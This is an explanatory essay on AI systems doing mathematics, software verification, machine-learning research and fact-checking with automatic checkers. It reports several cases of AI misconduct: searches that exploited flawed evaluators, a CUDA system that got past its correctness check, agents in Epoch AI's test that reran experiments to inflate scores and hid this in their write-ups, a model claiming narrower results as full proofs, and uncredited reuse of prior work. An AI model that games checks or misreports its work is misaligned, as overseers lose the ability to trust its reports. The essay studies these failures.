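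Several earlier attempts had failed even though Lean could check each step perfectly, because the agents also needed a record of the plan. Without one, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements showing how they depended on each other, and used it to choose what to attempt next. Excluding routine code, the failed attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof.

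### Open problems solved in 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem already had a human proof to follow, but one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, was still open. The problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Live Science*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with heavy use of AI, that the same can happen without an outside force. Lean code accompanies OpenAI's proof, and the November proof also has a version that a computer can check.

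On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs on his blog, and both have Lean versions. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The theorem shows that no formula-like sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the table's size.

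November also brought a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 prediction about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which still called the proof "alleged" on 21 November, reports that more than 175,000 modules had by then passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. Further tests and assessment by other mathematicians were still pending.

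These successes show that a language model with a checker can do more than rearrange solutions it has already seen. They fit the generate-and-test argument well, since the model produced proofs that nobody had and the checker confirmed that they were correct. It is less clear how much the checker helped the model find them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, writes that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

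OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, as Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out.

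Lean would have rejected a sign error in a proof it was checking. Still, the withdrawals are weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. One error caused all three, and because more than half of the manuscripts had no code, an error in a manuscript picked at random would more likely than not have been in one without code. A better comparison would need experts to read many formalised and unformalised papers.

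A paper can also come with Lean code that does not prove its main claim. The Xena Project, a blog about mathematics in Lean, counted 290 theorems in the release that came with code. For around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result. OpenAI published the code that went with each paper and did not claim that it proved the main theorem.

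The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure, which is what makes calculus possible on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to settle the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers go beyond that proof and include a claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

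### A misstated theorem

Even when the code appears to state the right theorem, it may say something else. The Xena Project gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, if $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n+b^n$ does not equal $c^n$. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 0 and $n$ to 3 gives $0+0=0$. Requiring $a$ and $b$ to be positive makes it true.

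Lean accepts the faulty line as a well-formed statement, but the line has no correct proof. A model trying to prove it would fail, and somebody would probably notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If a careless repair required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers. It would then be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

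Misleading definitions can make a proof appear to show something it doesn't, and automatic checks can miss this. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing a proof's axioms, the assumptions it rests on, exposed two of the tricks. Three others used misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including one by a second kernel. Only reading the formal statement and its definitions revealed them. The checker was sound in these cases, because each accepted theorem did follow from the definitions in the file.

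Five lines of definitions are easy to read, but research mathematics can need thousands. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of it, but the theorem's formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena Project blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the trickiest definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

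This is better evidence than it may seem, but only against wrong definitions that leave a group off the list. Such an error would have made the theorem false and unprovable. A definition that let in too many groups would have made the theorem easier to prove, and Lean would still have accepted the proof.

Software can help catch mismatches between a paper's claims and their formal versions. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a set of agents that check statistics papers in Lean. One agent writes and another reviews, and the software compares each formal statement with the paper before any proof attempt. It then records a fingerprint of the statement so that later changes can be detected. In three published papers with known errors, KAPPA found the error at the step named in the public correction. The same language model, using Lean without this procedure, reported some results as proved when it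 had proved only narrower versions.

### The proof in the paper and the proof in the code

Lean can also accept a formal proof when the argument printed in the paper is wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem to translate into Lean. The theorem was that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 when $x$ is 0, although the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it.

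OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code differ in a similar way. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the paper's lemma is false. The main theorem is proved either way, but anyone who wants to reuse the stronger lemma must check the paper's argument separately.

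They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. Their examples are a more useful warning, because the proof covers every possible text and gives little indication of how often a good translator will fail on a normal paper.

Lean also does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept a valid proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis. For famous open problems, mathematicians have already settled what the question means and why it matters. An agent that chooses its own questions does not have this help. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage.

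### How much the checker contributed

AlphaProof depended on Lean both in training and in its search for a proof. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem also depended on Lean, since the task was to write known mathematics in a form that Lean would accept. Many of the new results of 2026 came about differently, in that the checker confirmed a proof but may have done little to help find it. OpenAI describes its Navier–Stokes code as a formalisation of results presented in its papers, and Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, reports that the Lean verification took 17 hours.

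The 722 manuscripts are harder for the sceptics to explain. If most of the papers without code are right, the model must be good at avoiding or discarding bad arguments in ordinary prose, which is close to what Kambhampati says language models cannot do. Nobody yet knows how many are right, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. The model may also have learned from Lean's feedback during training, in which case its ability would still come partly from the checker.

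A model's doubts about its own work can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude was at first sceptical of one of its results about the zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis, and reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. Claude's formal proof is better evidence of whether the result is true than Claude's initial doubts or later confidence.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

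Proof assistants can check claims about programs as well as numbers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work used Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

The project turned the libraries' existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no permitted input could cause a crash. There are more than $2^{500,000,000}$ possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes, so even 100 billion test runs would cover almost none of them.

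OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. The proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, an XML parsing library.

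EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantees. The guarantees cover 239 test entry points, the places where a test calls a library, and only inputs under 64 megabytes. A program that calls the same library differently may reach code that the proofs do not cover. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of a RISC-V processor, a type much less common than the x86 processors in many personal computers and servers. If the model is wrong about the real machine, the guarantees may fail.

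Proofs for x86 are harder because its instructions are more complicated, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for one complete x86 program running on Linux. The proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A larger limit is that the theorems for the 123 libraries rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers put in the code). A library that reads a price of $10 as $100 and exits normally still satisfies them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that mistakes of this kind rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. Almost every program should avoid crashing, so one specification can serve all 123 libraries. The rest of a program's correct behavior differs from one program to the next,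 so somebody has to specify it for each one.

Sometimes a published standard supplies the specification, as when Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the standard for its data format. Most software has no such standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. For example, a natural specification for compression is that decompressing a file must restore the original, but a program that copies every file unchanged would meet it without saving any space.

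## Research steered by experiments and scores

Many research problems have a numerical score, such as the running time of an algorithm or the size of a mathematical object, that software can often calculate within seconds or minutes. A score can rank working solutions, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. For example, measuring the output size of compression programs shows which one compresses best and reveals any that copy files unchanged. Agents have had much less success in research where somebody has to interpret the data from an experiment.

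### Evolving programs against a score

Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but with no triangles and no loops of four links. Local search, a standard method, starts with a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps any change that raises the score. It often gets stuck at a mediocre network that no single change improves.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that appeared in *Nature* in January 2024, searches among short programs that build such objects. Short code can describe the best network for this problem but probably not most mediocre ones, so searching among programs helps to avoid the mediocre ones. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the most points a grid can hold with no three in a line.

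AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can change hundreds of lines of code where FunSearch changed at most 20. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe much the same procedure:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is software that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its pool and puts them in a prompt.
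3. A language model writes changed versions of them.
4. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
5. Programs that work and score well join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

The selection rules also preserve some variety, so that near-copies of one program don't take over the pool.

AlphaEvolve also generates candidates and tests them, but it scores each one instead of only passing or failing it. In the block-stacking loops, the checker accepted only a complete, correct plan. AlphaEvolve's model only has to write an improvement now and then, and a long series of small improvements can lead to a program that it could never have written in one attempt.

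AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model outputs per problem, while FunSearch needs millions, and it benefits from stronger models. It can also evolve programs that search for an object instead of building one directly. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far, so one compute-heavy call to the model produces a program that can search millions of candidates with little compute.

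Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. On one fairly easy problem, running a small model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published record and cost a few dollars in total.

One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets. Take a cube of $p \times p \times p$ points, where $p$ is a prime number and the coordinates wrap round at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a complete line of points in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For primes that are one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

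$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3+\tfrac{7}{8}p^2-\tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. When $p$ is 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The first two terms match the earlier record, so the improvement is a small one.

The evaluator had measured the sets only for particular primes, and testing individual primes cannot prove a formula for all of them. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, therefore derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof formalized one such proof in Lean. The proofs in four dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

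A score also cannot show that no better solution exists. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A contestant would also have had to prove that no other arrangement does better, which AlphaEvolve does not do because it looks only for examples.

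Human advice made a large difference. In a related problem on a grid of $q \times q$ points, the best known sets leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets leaving out only about $q \log q$, which is far fewer when $q$ is large. When the researchers told it that $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without saying how, it improved at once and eventually matched the known result. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that existing ideas can reach, and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

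### Flaws in the scoring program

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator. For example, some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can test only a limited number of points. If the evaluator tests only whole numbers, the function $x(x-1)$ passes, because it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number. But it equals −0.25 at $x=0.5$. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models.

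Such scoring flaws do more harm in evolutionary search than in repeated independent attempts. When attempts are independent, the share of wrong programs that pass stays about the same. In AlphaEvolve's loop, a program that exploits a flaw can earn a very high score, and the system then uses it as the starting point for more programs.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer, which took machine-learning code and wrote CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The system then combined the best kernels over many rounds. Sakana said some ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) recounts that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. Within days, Sakana backed away from its claims. In a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI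 CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way that a kernel that does nothing can pass as correct and extremely fast. The evaluator reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds an earlier correct answer. The lab recommends checking whether a claimed speed is plausible, which a person can do without finding the flaw.

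Hidden tests are another defence. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures the problem by scoring programs on realistic tasks that the agents could not see while improving their code.

Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running it. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours to set up a typical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked over many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A first version may be quick to write but have gaps that people notice only after the search finds them.

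### When each attempt takes hours

AlphaEvolve can make thousands of attempts because each one takes little computing time. Machine-learning experiments often involve training a model, which can occupy a GPU for hours. In 40 hours, one processor can run 1,440 tests of 100 seconds each, or 20 tests of two hours each. If one idea in 20 works, the 1,440 short tests will almost certainly include a success, but the 20 long ones have only about a 64% chance of including one.

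Scores also vary between training runs of the same method that start from different random points. Running each experiment three times would show how much they vary, but it would leave time for only six ideas, with a 26% chance that at least one works. Without repeats, a lucky score can be mistaken for progress. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above its true average.

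The research group Epoch AI saw agents take advantage of this in October 2026, in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents had to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

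GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and at equal training time it produced 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported inflated results, although both had identified in their transcripts that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the work.

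A score was available throughout this test, but it was noisy and each measurement took a lot of resources, so somebody still had to decide whether a higher score meant a better method.

Lack of new ideas was only part of the difficulty, because two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments with negative results.

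The test covers one innovation and sets a high standard. SDPO is a human idea that worked well enough to publish, and the comparison leaves out the human ideas that failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either.

### Research questions without a score

Some research questions have no agreed score for judging answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables have changed in character.

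Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for GPUs. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

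These tasks resemble the software work that agents already do well. A machine that crashes produces an error message, and it runs again once repaired. But an experiment can run perfectly and still be a poor test of the idea behind it, without producing any error message. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

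Small experiments make that mistake likely. If an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops each idea after one negative result will discard 70% of its good ideas. In the block-stacking loops, wrongly rejecting a plan usually meant just one more attempt, but a research agent may have only a handful of good ideas, and these agents began with their most ambitious ones. The agent working on tables had rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed looking for a new one, although it had 110 hours left. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

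The agents did receive criticism from an AI reviewer, which read successive drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be better at judging research than agents are at producing it, but concede that the evidence is inconclusive, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

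Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents withdrew attractive claims when their data contradicted them, so dishonesty does not explain these failures. Lack of money doesn't explain them either, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. But in a repeat of the table question, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small trials, leaving little for a larger test of its best candidate.

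Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Some of the researchers were also known to think that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to be imminent. The agents had to produce a paper and had no way to report failure, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings. Even so, it is hard to attribute the low scores to bias alone, because the experts were confident and the AI reviewers had noticed the same faults.

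### Better choice of experiments than the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached a much more favourable result. They wanted to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them, separately from how well it programs. The model under test described experiments in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out and reported back. Human experts worked through the same coding agent, so they and the models had the same help with programming.

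The eight new machine-learning tasks allowed 40 hours on one GPU per attempt. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two trying each task, and the best human attempt was the baseline. If that attempt took 40 GPU-hours to reach its final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of speed, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

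Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers the experts rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human attempts. The agents ran in different software in the two studies, but the large difference in outcome is probably due more to the tasks.

The scoring is a bigger reason for this than the fixed coding agent. When Opus 4.8 did the coding as well as the research, its multiplier was 0.80, practically the same as with the fixed agent. Every TasteVal task came with a clear measure of progress, which usually took under ten minutes to calculate and had little noise. The researcher model therefore did not have to decide what would count as an answer, and a bad idea got a low score.

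Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the measure on four tasks, so the models had to guess what the final score would reward and build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the measure, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't see it either.

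The models still had trouble interpreting results. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. This did little harm on TasteVal, because the scores had little noise and the final result came from a hidden test set, but it would do more harm in a problem like Epoch's.

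Among 540 of the models' final submissions, the labelling model found none with a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human submissions had one either. The result therefore does not by itself show that the models were less original than the humans. Of the human submissions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, and 8% changed a component.

A model can also reduce the number of experiments it needs by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models got about halfway from the accuracy of a crude guess, that the score will equal the previous one, to the limit set by random variation. When Opus 5.0 was made to keep thinking while experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. The extra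 thinking appeared to make it 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, though the confidence interval doesn't rule out zero improvement. If thinking can replace some experiments, expensive experiments will limit agents less than the number of retries suggests.

### People as the remaining judges

The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026 describes how AI companies now divide research work. Agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found in its research contest that models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, so the amount of human checking needed may depend heavily on the model.

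This division can speed up research even if agents remain poor judges. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the effect at Anthropic in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

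## Facts checked by web search

A research agent's report may contain hundreds of factual statements that no compiler or proof checker can check. Instead, the agent usually searches the web for what it has written and corrects any errors. Searching does no damage, so the agent can do this before anybody relies on the report. But a search engine only returns text, and something still has to judge whether that text shows a statement to be true or false.

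### One claim through the loop

Suppose a model writes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions the film *The Devil's Advocate* and says who directed it. A typical loop works like this:

1. The model drafts the biography.
2. It splits the draft into statements with one fact each, such as "Taylor Hackford directed the film".
3. It replaces "the film" with the title, so that the statement makes sense alone.
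4. It writes a search query and receives short extracts or whole pages.
5. It decides whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.
6. If the statement lacks support, the model corrects or deletes it, and may search again.

A fact checker's verdict can depend on which source it checks. FActScore, an early fact checker, compared each statement with a single Wikipedia page. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, report that FActScore marked a true statement about Hackford as unsupported because the statement was missing from Flaherty's page, though it appears on the film's page. When pages disagree, the model must also decide which one to trust.

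Step 5 can go wrong even with the right source. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". But according to the cited paper, the answers should not change over time. Someone who checked only that paper's title and subject would have accepted the claim.

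When a model checks a fact by web search, it has to judge whether the passage it finds supports the statement, whereas a compiler rejects faulty code regardless of the model's judgment. A tendency to accept plausible statements can therefore return when the model compares the statement with the passage. Checking against a passage should still be easier than relying on memory.

### The first experiments

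Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, tested how much outside evidence helps. ChatGPT answered questions from three collections, then criticised and revised its answers up to three times. In one condition it could search Google and read up to 400 characters from the top page. In another it had to produce the evidence from memory. The researchers also ran the search condition with extra help, by applying corrections only to answers that were actually wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

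| Questions | First answer | Self-critique | Critique with search | Search, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |

Search helped much more than self-critique. Self-critique did little here, though it did less harm than Stechly and colleagues later found in most of their puzzles. The last column shows that even with search, the model still needed help identifying wrong answers. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT gained 8 points when somebody else had picked out the wrong answers, and about 2 when it had to decide for itself. It lost most of the possible gain by also "correcting" answers that were already right.

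In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which scores a finished text without revising it. SAFE splits the text into individual facts, runs up to five Google searches for each, and has a language model judge whether the results support it. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts and cost about a twentieth as much as the raters. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If that sample was typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts, plus any that it and the raters misjudged in the same way.

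The raters were crowd workers. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Zhao and colleagues later compared SAFE with the majority verdict of three annotators on 786 facts from biographies. SAFE's verdicts matched the majority 84.5% of the time, and each biography cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes to check. Their own checker consulted Wikipedia first and ran a single Google search only if that failed. Its verdicts matched the majority 89.3% of the time, for about $0.07 and seven minutes per biography. SAFE's extra searches often returned the same results, and sometimes distracted the model that judged them.

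SAFE also reads only the snippets on a search results page. Fan and colleagues point out that the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or footnote that no snippet shows, and that an ambiguous snippet can seem to confirm a false claim.

### Whether citations exist and support the text

Many research agents now cite a web page after each claim, so a reader can at least follow the link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links from ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. Between 3% and 13% did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that the model invented them. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

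Broken links are easy to fix because software can test a link without understanding the page. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker, each model's share of broken links fell below 1%, with GPT-5.1's falling from 16% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also used the checker, but it kept proposing addresses the checker had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were broken.

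A working link may lead to a page that does not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with citations, and a language model then compared each sentence with the page it cited. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
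| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Anyone who clicks a few links and skims the pages will therefore get too good an impression of the report.

The cited pages supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models searched more. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls to 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up which facts came from which source. The scoring may exaggerate the decline, because the software checks each cited page separately. If a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations fail. Longer searches probably produce more sentences like that.

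Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, provide better evidence that combining sources is the hard part. They examined three open-source systems in which agents pass information to one another, and checked a sample of each agent's sentences against the material it had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if that material did not support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

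In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of the errors first appeared when the main agent assembled the text. About a third of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were faulty citations to material that did support the text. The measurements are approximate because the automatic judge matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences, but the gap between 1–15% and 62% is far too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

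People who know the subject also find many faults. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants credit their work, which may have made them strict about sourcing, but that interest is less likely to explain the major inaccuracies.

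### Accuracy with search switched off

These error rates do not mean that search is useless. Fan and colleagues asked models difficult questions in four fields, followed each with two more, and required citations. They ran two models with and without web search. The figures are the percentage of claims with a missing source or one that did not support them, except in coding, where they are the percentage of answers containing an invented package, function or argument:

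| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Opus's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, though it did not help in every field. The error rates without search understate the models' knowledge, because a true statement with a wrong citation counted as an error, and citing papers from memory is hard.

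Search was better at fixing missing sources than unsupported details. On research questions, it reduced GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references from 28% to 6%, but its rate of content that the cited source did not support only fell from 74% to 52%. Part of the reason was that the models could not open many papers, which were in PDF format. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus, which relied more on encyclopedias, and Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the two models.

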